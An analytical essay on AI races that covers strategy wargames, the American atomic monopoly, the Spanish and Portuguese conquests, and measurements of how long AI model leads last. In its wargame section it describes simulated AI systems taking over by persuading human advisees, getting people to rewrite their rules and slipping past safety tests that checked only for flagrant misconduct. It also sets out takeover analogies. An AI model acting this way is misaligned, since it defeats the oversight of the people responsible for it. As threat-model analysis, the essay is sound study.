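An exercise like this can show whether officials understand a warning, disagree about who should act, or lack a plan they turn out to need, but not which country would win a race, because nobody plays the other country. The committee can only recommend cooperation with China, for example, and the designers have to decide whether China would accept. The designers also influence what the committee recommends by choosing which options its staff presents, although experienced players may reject them all.

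### A cautious leader and a cautious follower

The AI Futures Project runs a longer exercise with more roles. People play the American and Chinese governments, leading AI companies, Europe and the AI safety community, and one person plays the AI systems. The AI systems' goals are chosen at random and may be good, dangerous or a mixture of the two.

A participant in two of these games described how they ended. In the first, the American government was far more worried about AI and more competent than the players expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible, and humans won easily. In the second, China's government was the worried and competent one. It refused to accept either American dominance or a high risk of disaster, the other players behaved much as they expected their real counterparts to, and the AI systems won easily.

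The difference came from bargaining power. When the United States offered a pause, China was willing to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future, because otherwise it would probably lose the race. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the United States to support it. In the second game, when China wanted the pause, it had little to offer an American government that was ahead and didn't fear losing control.

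If this is right, a careful leader can improve everyone's safety much more than an equally careful follower can. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader must cut corners to stay ahead of a hostile follower, but in this exercise the leader could persuade the follower to stop by offering it a share of the prize. The leader's good intentions therefore mattered a great deal, but they do not explain how it got ahead.

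Two games are very little evidence for this. If a coin toss had decided each one, a human win followed by an AI win would happen a quarter of the time. The designers also chose how far ahead the United States was and how soon superintelligence would arrive. The second game started only about nine months before superintelligence arrived, which left China little time to change anything. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought China could have played more boldly and pushed for a deal sooner, and he wanted to try the scenario again.

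The AI's victory in the second game depended heavily on persuasion. The players assumed that everyone important would need AI advisers, and the AI systems used disagreements between people to advance their own goals. Some of the people they influenced changed the AI's written rules, bringing them closer to what it wanted. American companies missed the danger because their safety tests mainly covered flagrant misconduct, which this AI avoided. The participant who described the games was not sure that real systems would be so persuasive.

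The exercise also produced a struggle for power inside an American AI company. One of the AI's goals was to follow its written rules, which required it to obey its operator, so it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write its instructions. Davidson and his co-authors warn of this kind of danger when they describe how a small group might seize power. The game adds a plausible account of how this could happen, but no evidence of how likely it is.

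These games take six hours or more. The person running one has to decide quickly whether an unexpected move works, such as a missile strike on data centres or an attempt to win over a foreign government. Without time to think it through, that person may let a poor plan succeed or a creative one fail.

In some wargames, people whose main aim is to protect others don't play a state or an AI company. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw for a wargame about AGI and animal welfare. Moves by the great powers and shocks to the food supply repeatedly overrode their efforts, and mass campaigns struggled against political crackdowns. However, the designers had to decide how much influence campaigners would have in such a crisis, and the animals might have fared better if the game had given campaigners more allies in government.

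## The historical record: nuclear monopoly, conquest, new markets and wars

Real races, unlike wargames, don't depend on a designer's choices about how large a lead is and what it can do, but history offers very few to study. The race for the atomic bomb is the closest to a race for decisive strategic advantage. The United States won it, had the world's only atomic weapons for four years, and did not use them to dominate everyone else.

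### The race against Germany

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, which the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write, warning President Roosevelt that the discovery might lead to extremely powerful bombs and hinting that Germany was interested. Szilard, Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe all joined the American project after leaving Europe because of Nazi persecution or Mussolini's racial laws. Germany and Italy therefore lost some of their best physicists through their own cruelty. It is hard to say how much this affected the race, because the United States also had a far larger economy and factories that no enemy could bomb.

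Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb. In 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to be used in the war, and its physicists never built a working reactor. Allied investigators had discovered most of this by the end of 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos when he learned that Germany had given up, but almost all his colleagues stayed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote in April 1945 that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Makhijani, who quotes the memo, says this is a terrible irony, if true.

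The project still had a purpose, since the United States was at war with Japan. American leaders had also long wanted more from the bomb than protection against Germany. According to *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb*, Roosevelt thought it could strengthen American power and influence the peace. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) argued that a continued American lead would make the country much safer and world peace more likely. An AI project that people join only to stop a worse rival may likewise continue after the rival drops out, for purposes they did not choose.

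Two days later, in notes for a meeting with the new president, Harry Truman, Stimson wrote that leading in this weapon gave the United States a moral responsibility for any disaster that followed from it (Stimson 1945, *Stimson Memo of Discussion with Truman*). He expected that controlling the weapon would require more intrusive inspections than anyone had considered.

### Four years alone

As Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates it, the monopoly lasted from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet one on 29 August 1949. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the size of the arsenal in each year. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher numbers:

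| Year | Weapons (Department of Energy) | Total power in megatons (Department of Energy) | Weapons (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

The department drew its figures from the government's records but warned that it might revise them. In both series, the United States had at most a few dozen weapons until 1948.

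The United States would have struggled to use even the few atomic bombs it had during its nuclear monopoly. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, only about 30 to 35 American bombers could carry an atomic bomb between 1946 and mid-1948, and they could not reach Soviet targets without foreign bases. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one weapon. In mid-1948 the assembly teams could prepare two bombs a day, so that year's 50 would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late in 1948, he ordered a simulated attack, and no crew hit its target. Half the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet away, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to be effective.

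The Soviet army had about 175 divisions. In March 1949, British planners thought the Western powers could muster about ten to meet an attack. American planners expected to lose most of continental Europe within months, retreat to Britain and the Middle East, bomb Soviet industry slowly and then mobilise for a long land war. The United States therefore lacked a decisive strategic advantage for most of its four-year nuclear monopoly.

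The monopoly may still have made Stalin more careful. He withdrew his troops from Iran in 1946 after the Iranians sought American support, and dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan. The bomb did not deter every challenge, since in June 1948 he cut the land routes to the Western sectors of Berlin. But he left the air routes open, did not jam the radars that guided Western supply planes, and ended the blockade after eleven months. The study quotes the historian David Holloway's conclusion that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more restrained in using force but less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak. It also reports that there is little direct evidence of how Soviet leaders weighed the bomb during the Berlin crisis.

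### Calls to strike first

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes a board of scientists and officers that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll. In December 1947 the board recommended that the United States revise its traditional idea of aggression, arguing that only offensive measures could protect it from a surprise atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, marked the relevant paragraphs and sent them to Truman. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, one of the board's advisers, strongly advocated a preventive war in a secret 1948 memo.

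The public calls for war that Gentile describes came about a year after the monopoly ended. In August 1950, Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards, General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended in a newspaper interview that the United States attack the Soviet Union, and the head of the air force removed him. The timing fits Fearon's account of declining states, which have more reason to attack as their rivals catch up. But the Korean War had begun in June, and the American arsenal had grown to about 300 weapons, so an attack had also become easier to imagine and to carry out.

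Historians disagree about how widespread support for preventive war was. Gentile quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought it was a live issue only for a "very small but earnest minority". According to a roundtable by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians, Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse toward it was much stronger than many scholars have believed.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, but Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that he publicly supported a form of preventive war soon after 1945 and later denied for a time that he had held such a view. Russell wanted to bring the Soviet Union into a world government so that a later war would not destroy civilisation.

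Russell's aims were benevolent in the sense that matters here, and they led him to favour decisive action, much as Yudkowsky's led him to the idea of a pivotal act. No nuclear war has followed in more than seventy-five years, which suggests that Russell overrated the danger of waiting, though people could have survived a high risk by luck. If the United States had followed the advice of its most worried citizens, it would have killed a great many people to prevent a war that did not happen.

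### An offer to share control

In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities, inspect every country and punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that many such proposals began from the fact that nuclear energy has both peaceful and military uses, so an authority could not just ban it.

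Soviet negotiators wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and they refused to give up the veto. The plan was effectively dead by the end of the year.

Each side was asking the other to take the greater risk, so either could have refused even a sincere offer. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own project and admit foreign inspectors while the United States still had bombs. If the Americans had then decided to keep them, the Soviets would have been further behind. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have given up its main counter to the Soviet army before anybody could check whether the Soviets were building a bomb in secret.

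The United States could have made its offer more convincing by pausing production of atomic weapons. *Weekly Document 14 Tolman on the Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture 1946* (2012) describes how the physicist Richard Tolman, Baruch's scientific adviser, analysed whether it should do so at once. The United States did not stop production, though it made only four weapons in 1947. After its monopoly ended, it had less interest in a deal on atomic weapons alone. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret review of strategy from 1950, warned that such a deal would disarm the Americans more than the Soviets, whose strength was in conventional forces.

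### How the lead ended

"The balance has been broken," Stalin told his scientists after Hiroshima, and he ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb as soon as the war was over. By then, everyone knew that such a bomb worked, which had been the hardest secret to keep. Davidson makes a similar point about OpenAI's o1 model.

Spies supplied much of the rest of the information. An August 1945 rule in the State Department's historical collection allowed officials to release only what a foreign government could easily learn "without recourse to espionage". By then, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at Los Alamos, had given Soviet agents details of the plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet weapon closely copied. Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, so espionage shortened the monopoly by about two or three years but did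 not cause it to end.

Hall later said he acted because he feared what an American monopoly might lead to. Whether or not he was right, his decision is an example of the unilateralist's curse. Many scientists knew enough to break the monopoly and nearly all kept the secret, but their restraint achieved little once one or two decided differently. As Kokotajlo argues, a project run mostly by AI systems might have fewer people like Hall.

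Most American officials expected to stay ahead for longer. Groves suggested that the Soviets might need twenty years. In July 1949, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one the following month. *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* (Wolk, 2000) reports that the Secretary of Defense preferred for a while to believe that the Soviets had only had a laboratory accident. Some scientists had judged the situation better. In the *Letter to Secretary of War Henry Stimson* of August 1945, Robert Oppenheimer and other scientific advisers wrote that they could not outline a programme that would keep the United States dominant in atomic weapons for decades, or be sure that dominance would protect it.

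### Why the monopoly did not become domination

A leader's restraint is good evidence of its character only if it could have acted differently. Suppose historians start out thinking a leader is equally likely to be scrupulous or ruthless. If its advantage is overwhelming, a scrupulous leader might hold back 90% of the time and a ruthless one 20% of the time. Seeing it hold back should make the historians 82% confident that it is scrupulous. But if the advantage is so weak that a scrupulous leader would always hold back and a ruthless one would do so 95% of the time, their confidence should rise only to 51%. The United States was probably closer to the second case until 1948.

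*The United States had too few weapons.* A handful of bombs in 1946 could not have defeated a country that had survived the German invasion of 1941. Even in 1949, according to a study that Gentile describes, atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would have destroyed 30 to 40% of industry without breaking public morale, and might have united people behind Stalin. This explanation applies only partly to AI. A company that has trained a powerful system can run as many copies as its chips allow, and could use them to attack computer networks without waiting for factories to build anything. If it needed new weapons, it would still have to wait for factories, as the Americans did.

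American planners lacked good information about where to bomb, and they misjudged how soon the nuclear monopoly would end. A government that expects to stay ahead until 1953 has less reason to attack in 1948, so ignorance of the Soviet project may have helped keep the peace. The leader in an AI race could make the same mistake, or it could act because it wrongly thought a rival was about to catch up. Better spying by AI would reduce both errors, but it would also help an attacker find targets.

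An American attack during the nuclear monopoly would probably have led the Soviet army to occupy the countries that the United States most wanted to protect. Today, several nuclear-armed states could do an attacker much greater harm. In this respect, the current rivalry between the United States and China, which the historian Ferguson (2026) compares to the nuclear arms race in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, resembles the years after 1949 more than the monopoly. The threat of such harm would restrain a leader in AI much less if its AI could disarm everyone else first.

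*Moral restraint.* Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Americans had a strong tradition of not striking first, and *NSC 68* rejected a surprise attack partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. But Truman had already approved the bombing of two Japanese cities, and he told his Secretary of Defense that he would use atomic weapons again if he had to. Gentile warns against attributing Truman's later views to a period when the military was planning to win an atomic war, not just to deter one. Moral restraint applied mainly to starting a war and was much weaker once one had begun.

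The years after the monopoly are somewhat better evidence of restraint. By 1953 the United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons, many times the Soviet total, and it still did not attack. *NSC 68* had said that the country was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force agreements on Moscow. But Soviet bombers could by then have destroyed European cities, so fear, as well as conscience, was still a reason not to attack.

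Moral restraint may be the explanation that applies least to AI. Preventive war in 1948 would have meant burning cities full of people who had been American allies three years earlier. A leader in AI might be able to shut down its rivals' data centres without killing anyone. Many decent people who would have refused to order the burning of cities would be tempted to order such a shutdown, especially if they thought it would save the world.

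American restraint did little to reassure the Soviet government. Stalin said after the Soviet test in 1949 that if his scientists had taken another year or eighteen months, the Americans might have "tested" the bomb on the Soviet Union. This fear gave him a strong reason to hurry, whatever Truman intended.

### Small leads that became empires

Kokotajlo uses three Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century to argue that an actor with a fairly small advantage can dominate much larger rivals. He is answering people who think an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined.

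Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, which had more than 200,000 people, and took the emperor hostage. He lost the city to a revolt, then captured it in 1521. Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory with 168 soldiers in 1532, during a civil war. He promised the emperor a peaceful meeting and seized him there. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, but captured several of the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean.

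Kokotajlo doubts that weapons explain all this, since some of Albuquerque's opponents had more guns than he did. Kokotajlo guesses that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had done this before. The Aztecs and Incas had never met anyone like them, whereas the Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts around Africa for decades, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

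Many historians give disease a large role in the conquests, since a population dying of smallpox can't organise a good defence. Kokotajlo answers that the disease reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had entered the capital and seized the emperor, that it killed Cortés's allies too, and that it played no part in the Portuguese victories. These are fair points about how the conquests began, but they are weaker for Peru, where an epidemic had struck the Incas before Pizarro arrived. Disease also helps explain why Spanish rule lasted, because native populations kept shrinking as more settlers came.

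Local allies matter even more to the comparison with AI. In the final attack on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so roughly 1% of his army was Spanish. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall criticises accounts that credit everything to a few exceptional Spaniards, and stresses the role of native allies who had their own reasons to fight. Tlaxcala, the most important of these allies, saw the war as a chance to defeat an old enemy with some useful foreign help. The Spaniards' small lead was enough to defeat the Aztec empire because many of its neighbours and subjects wanted it to fall.

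Kokotajlo accepts that allies were crucial, which fits his argument about AI. He imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers ending up in charge. In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that reading more history had not changed his overall view.

He also denies that he chose only successes, arguing that three great conquests by people from one small region are unlikely to be a coincidence. But some expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived. Albuquerque failed to capture Aden in 1513, so the Portuguese never fully closed the Red Sea route to their competitors. Full control often came long after the famous victories. An independent Inca state, for example, survived until 1572.

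The Aztecs had about two years to understand what they were facing. A rival with more warning can copy the leader, as Japan did. It saw what Western weapons had done to China, and after American warships arrived in 1853 it modernised its army and industry and stayed independent. Today's governments have had years of public warnings about AI, which makes them more like Japan, but they may be more like the Aztecs if AI systems become much better at deception and strategy within a few months.

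These conquests give no support to the idea that benevolent actors win. Pizarro broke his promise of peace, and the Spanish later betrayed the allies who had fought beside them. Winter's *Conquest* cites the priest Bartolomé de Las Casas, who described massacres by both Cortés and Pizarro. Deceit helped them win, since the emperor would hardly have let Pizarro approach if he had known what Pizarro planned.

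### Being first in a market

Famous winners are easier to find than forgotten failures. The same problem misled researchers who studied whether companies benefit from being first in a new market.

In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery described three ways a firm can benefit from entering a market first. It may gain a technological lead by learning from experience or taking out patents. It may secure scarce assets, such as the best locations or suppliers, before anyone else wants them. And its customers may stay because switching is expensive or because they trust what they know. Latecomers, however, can copy an invention for less than the pioneer spent on it, wait to see what customers want, and adopt a new technology while the pioneer is still committed to the old one.

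Early statistical studies found that pioneers had nearly 30% of their markets on average, but most of these studies used databases of companies that still existed. Suppose ten companies each pioneer a product, five go out of business, and the other five each have 20% of their markets. A survey of the survivors will find an average share of 20%, when the average for all ten pioneers is 10%. Such surveys also relied on companies to say whether they had been first, and a successful company may forget a small rival that came before it.

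Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis corrected for both problems in *Pioneer Advantage: Marketing Logic or Marketing Legend?* (1993). They used reports from the time to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47% of pioneers had failed and that pioneers' average market share was only 10%. The companies that led each market in its early growth did much better, even though they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Pampers, for example, went on sale in 1961, but a disposable nappy called Chux had been available since the 1930s.

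All three of Lieberman and Montgomery's advantages could apply to AI. A leading developer learns from its users, can buy chips that others then can't get, and may keep customers whose software depends on its models. The 13-year gap is less relevant because it comes mostly from consumer goods that changed slowly, and a follower that took 13 years to respond to an intelligence explosion would be far too late. Golder and Tellis's results are better evidence against assuming that inventors will profit most from their inventions. A pioneer in their study also risked only its own business, since Pampers couldn't stop other companies from making nappies.

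### Whether democracies win wars

Research on markets measures how often the first company wins, but not whether the winner is well-intentioned. Research on wars is a little more relevant, because political scientists have compared democracies with other states. Democracy is a poor measure of benevolence, since democracies have conquered colonies and bombed civilians. But democratic governments are accountable to more of their own people than other governments are, and many advocates of an American victory in AI rely on this difference.

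In *Powerful Pacifists* (1992), David Lake found that democracies won 21 of the 26 wars they fought against autocracies between 1816 and 1988. He argued that voters limit how much democratic governments take for themselves, which leaves those governments with more wealth and public support to draw on in a war. He also argued that democracies tend to help each other.

Dan Reiter and Allan Stam reported a similar pattern in *Democracies at War* (2002), but explained it differently:

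| | Won when it started the war | Won when it was the target |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 93% | 63% |
| Dictatorships | 60% | 34% |

They argue that democracies win wars because their soldiers fight with more initiative and because elected leaders, who expect voters to punish a defeat, start only the wars they are likely to win. They found little evidence that democracies won by outspending their enemies or by helping one another.

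A state can improve its war record by choosing its wars carefully, even if it is no stronger than its rivals. Suppose two equally powerful states each have ten chances to start a war, with a 90% chance of winning in five of them and a 40% chance in the other five. A state that fights only the first five will win 90% of its wars on average, while one that fights all ten will win 65%. If this explains the record of democracies, that record gives little reason to expect them to win an AI race, because a democracy that races for fear of falling behind has not chosen a contest it expects to win. The same caution might be more useful in persuading it not to race.

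In *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009), Alexander Downes questioned Reiter and Stam's finding that democracies are more likely to win wars. They had left out wars that ended in a draw and had counted states that joined a war later as if they were its original targets. When Downes included draws and put the joiners in a separate group, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. He also argued that electoral pressure helped push Lyndon Johnson into a war he might otherwise have avoided. Johnson sent American troops into Vietnam in 1965 despite serious doubts about victory, partly because he feared the domestic consequences of losing the country to communism.

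A few large coalitions also strongly influence the results from such data. Britain and the United States count as democratic winners of the Second World War, but Stalin's army did most of the land fighting against Germany. A democracy's victory as the ally of a dictatorship is weak evidence that democracy was the reason it won.

### How much a few cases can bear

Of these cases, only the atomic bomb involved a race for a weapon that might have decided the world's future. If leaders in that position used their advantage half the time, a single case would still have a 50% chance of ending in restraint. Even five cases of restraint in a row would be weak evidence, because if each leader had a 30% chance of trying to dominate, all five would hold back about 17% of the time.

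Benevolent winners are also hard to count. The United States of 1945 had just killed well over 100,000 people, most of them civilians, with two atomic bombs, and it denied many of its Black citizens the vote. It also proposed international control of its most powerful weapon and helped to rebuild Germany and Japan. The record therefore contains one benevolent winner or none, depending on whether one considers the United States benevolent.

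It is much easier to say that an American victory was better than a German one would have been. That comparison shows why it can matter enormously who wins, but not that better actors tend to win. Stalin's Soviet Union built the bomb second, only four years behind, and would have had a monopoly if the American project had failed.

Winners also shape the record that later generations use to judge them. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish accounts of the conquest of Mexico recast it as a just war. If an AI developer gains a decisive and permanent lead, historians may have to rely on its own account of why it deserved to win.

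## How long leads in AI have lasted, and what produced them

The United States kept its atomic monopoly for four years. In AI, a model has typically held first place in public rankings for about seven weeks, although every model to rank first since 2023 has been American.

The ranking comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. AI models don't all take the same tests, so their average scores aren't comparable. For its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch estimates every model's ability and every test's difficulty together. For example, model A might score 80% on an easy test and model B 50% on a hard one. If a third model scores 80% on the easy test but only 30% on the hard one, it is level with A and behind B, so B is probably better than A. Because Epoch fits all the data at once, new results can slightly change an old model's score. Developers may publish only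 their most flattering results, so Epoch also uses its own tests and independent rankings.

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and its GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. First place then changed 17 times by the middle of 2026. The longest lead after GPT-4's was held by OpenAI's o1 and lasted a little over three months.

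These figures are for individual models, and companies have led for longer. OpenAI's o1-mini set a record in September 2024, o1 beat it in December, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 at the end of March 2025, so OpenAI led for six and a half months. Some changes at the top are too small to mean much. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in April 2026, compared with 157.7 for GPT-5.4 Pro, and Epoch AI's margins of error for the two overlap almost completely. Epoch finds the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 1.7-point difference is worth about six weeks of progress.

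No company had a clear lead by November 2026. The top two models on Epoch's index were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 had just passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

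### What a public ranking can hide

Companies sometimes keep their best models private. Suppose one company finishes a model in January and releases it in June, while a rival finishes an equally good one in April and releases it in May. The ranking will show the rival taking the lead in May, even though it was three months behind.

OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Cyber model only to approved security customers. PYMNTS reports that in testing the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. A company attempting a decisive action would use its best system even if it had never released it, so the lead that matters is the gap between companies' best systems, including unreleased ones. That gap could be smaller than the one between public models, since followers may have unreleased models too.

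### Open models and Chinese models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download and run it. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, but some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed, and some American models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, are open.

Two government bodies, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), test how far such models trail the leaders. The main estimates come from CAISI (2026), UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* by Barry and others at Epoch, and *China's AI runs on American chips*, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours published in late 2026.

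| Comparison | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models, hacking tasks, mid-2026 | UK AISI | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking tasks | Barry | 6 to 7 months |
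| Chinese and American models, late 2026 | 80,000 Hours | 6.5 months |

Part of the variation comes from what counts as catching up. Epoch re-estimates its scores many times from random samples of the test results. For the four-month figure, it counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of those samples. If the open model's main score has to be higher, the lag is six months. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Four months is therefore a generous estimate of how close open models are.

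The choice of tests matters even more. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, and eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and some are private, which makes them harder for developers to train for. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%.

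CAISI combines its results with a formula that psychologists use to compare students who sit different exams. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then rescales ability so that 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

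Some measures can make this gap look trivial. In *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), The Business Times reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the American lead had fallen to a record low of 3% by October. The figure compares two scores on LiveBench, 83.4 for Anthropic's best model and 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. It doesn't measure how long DeepSeek will take to gain the last 2.3 points. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so one set of tests is a poor way to follow the gap over several years.

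A model can also catch up at one kind of work and remain far behind at another. Axios based the headline of *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that beat the leading American models in tests of building web pages. A week later, the two government institutes reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that they had asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained the most serious kind of control, the ability to run any code, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 gained it in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

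Estimates of the trend also conflict. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking ability, which was six to ten months for most of 2025, had since narrowed. Epoch's average gap in general ability rose slightly, from three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. Neither change is large enough to show that followers are about to catch up or fall too far behind to do so. First place changes often, but the American lead over China has stayed at roughly half a year. If both sides advance at 14 points a year, a follower that stays seven months behind stays about 8 points behind. Under superexponential growth, by contrast, a fixed delay produces an ever wider gap in capability.

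### Computing power and money

80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, considers advanced chips and memory the main limit on Chinese developers. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian adds that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that the extra power can't make up for missing chips.

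A sixteenfold advantage that produces a lead of about six months is a smaller return than one might expect. Epoch's estimates of the computing used to train individual models suggest why:

| Model | Developer | Release | Training computation (trillion trillion operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3 | 133 |
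| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

If these estimates are right, xAI used more than seven times as much computation as OpenAI and got a slightly worse model. Moonshot matched xAI's model about six months later with roughly a ninetieth of the computation. Epoch calls its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and none of the figures includes developers' earlier experiments. Even so, the differences are large enough to show that the biggest training run doesn't always produce the best model, and that followers can match a leader's earlier results with much less computation.

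American AI companies have much more money to spend on chips than Chinese ones. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. But followers can raise money from investors before they earn much from customers. CAISI notes that Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of $65 billion by July 2026.

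### Researchers and ideas

Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions. Chinese researchers made up 35.7% of top AI researchers in the United States that year, so the American lead over China depends partly on Chinese talent. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments, so they struggle to lure these researchers back.

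The study followed people who had already moved, so it can't show what today's graduates will do. 80,000 Hours says more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and a growing number stay there to work. A large staff also matters less than one might think. DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025 but was only months behind.

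Small teams can keep up partly because good ideas spread. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Since then, Epoch's record has risen by 14 points a year, more than double the 6 for models that don't reason this way. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, about four months after OpenAI's. By May 2025, an updated R1 scored 142.2, almost level with the 142.7 that OpenAI's o1 had scored five months earlier, so the idea gave OpenAI a lead of less than half a year over a much smaller company.

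Future ideas may be harder to copy. Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text, mostly from the public internet, and then on specialised tasks. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Qian, estimates that the second stage took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and will take 55% by late 2026. Followers can't collect a rival's private training tasks as easily as they can collect public web pages. Chinese developers still buy some of their training tasks from outside suppliers.

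### Copying, theft and export controls

A follower can also train its model on the answers of a rival's model, which is called distillation. The Decoder suggests that this may explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Anyone can buy large numbers of ordinary coding answers from an American model, but American companies try to stop the public versions of their models from helping with cyberattacks. A model trained on those answers might therefore be excellent at building web pages but poor at exploiting software. The results would look similar if Moonshot had put more effort into coding, so they are only weak evidence of distillation.

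Someone who stole the complete files of a leading model could match it at once. If a Chinese developer had done so and released the result, the gap on Epoch's index should have fallen close to zero, but it has never been less than four months. This is some evidence against such thefts, but it doesn't rule out smaller thefts of designs or training methods, or a stolen model that a government kept secret.

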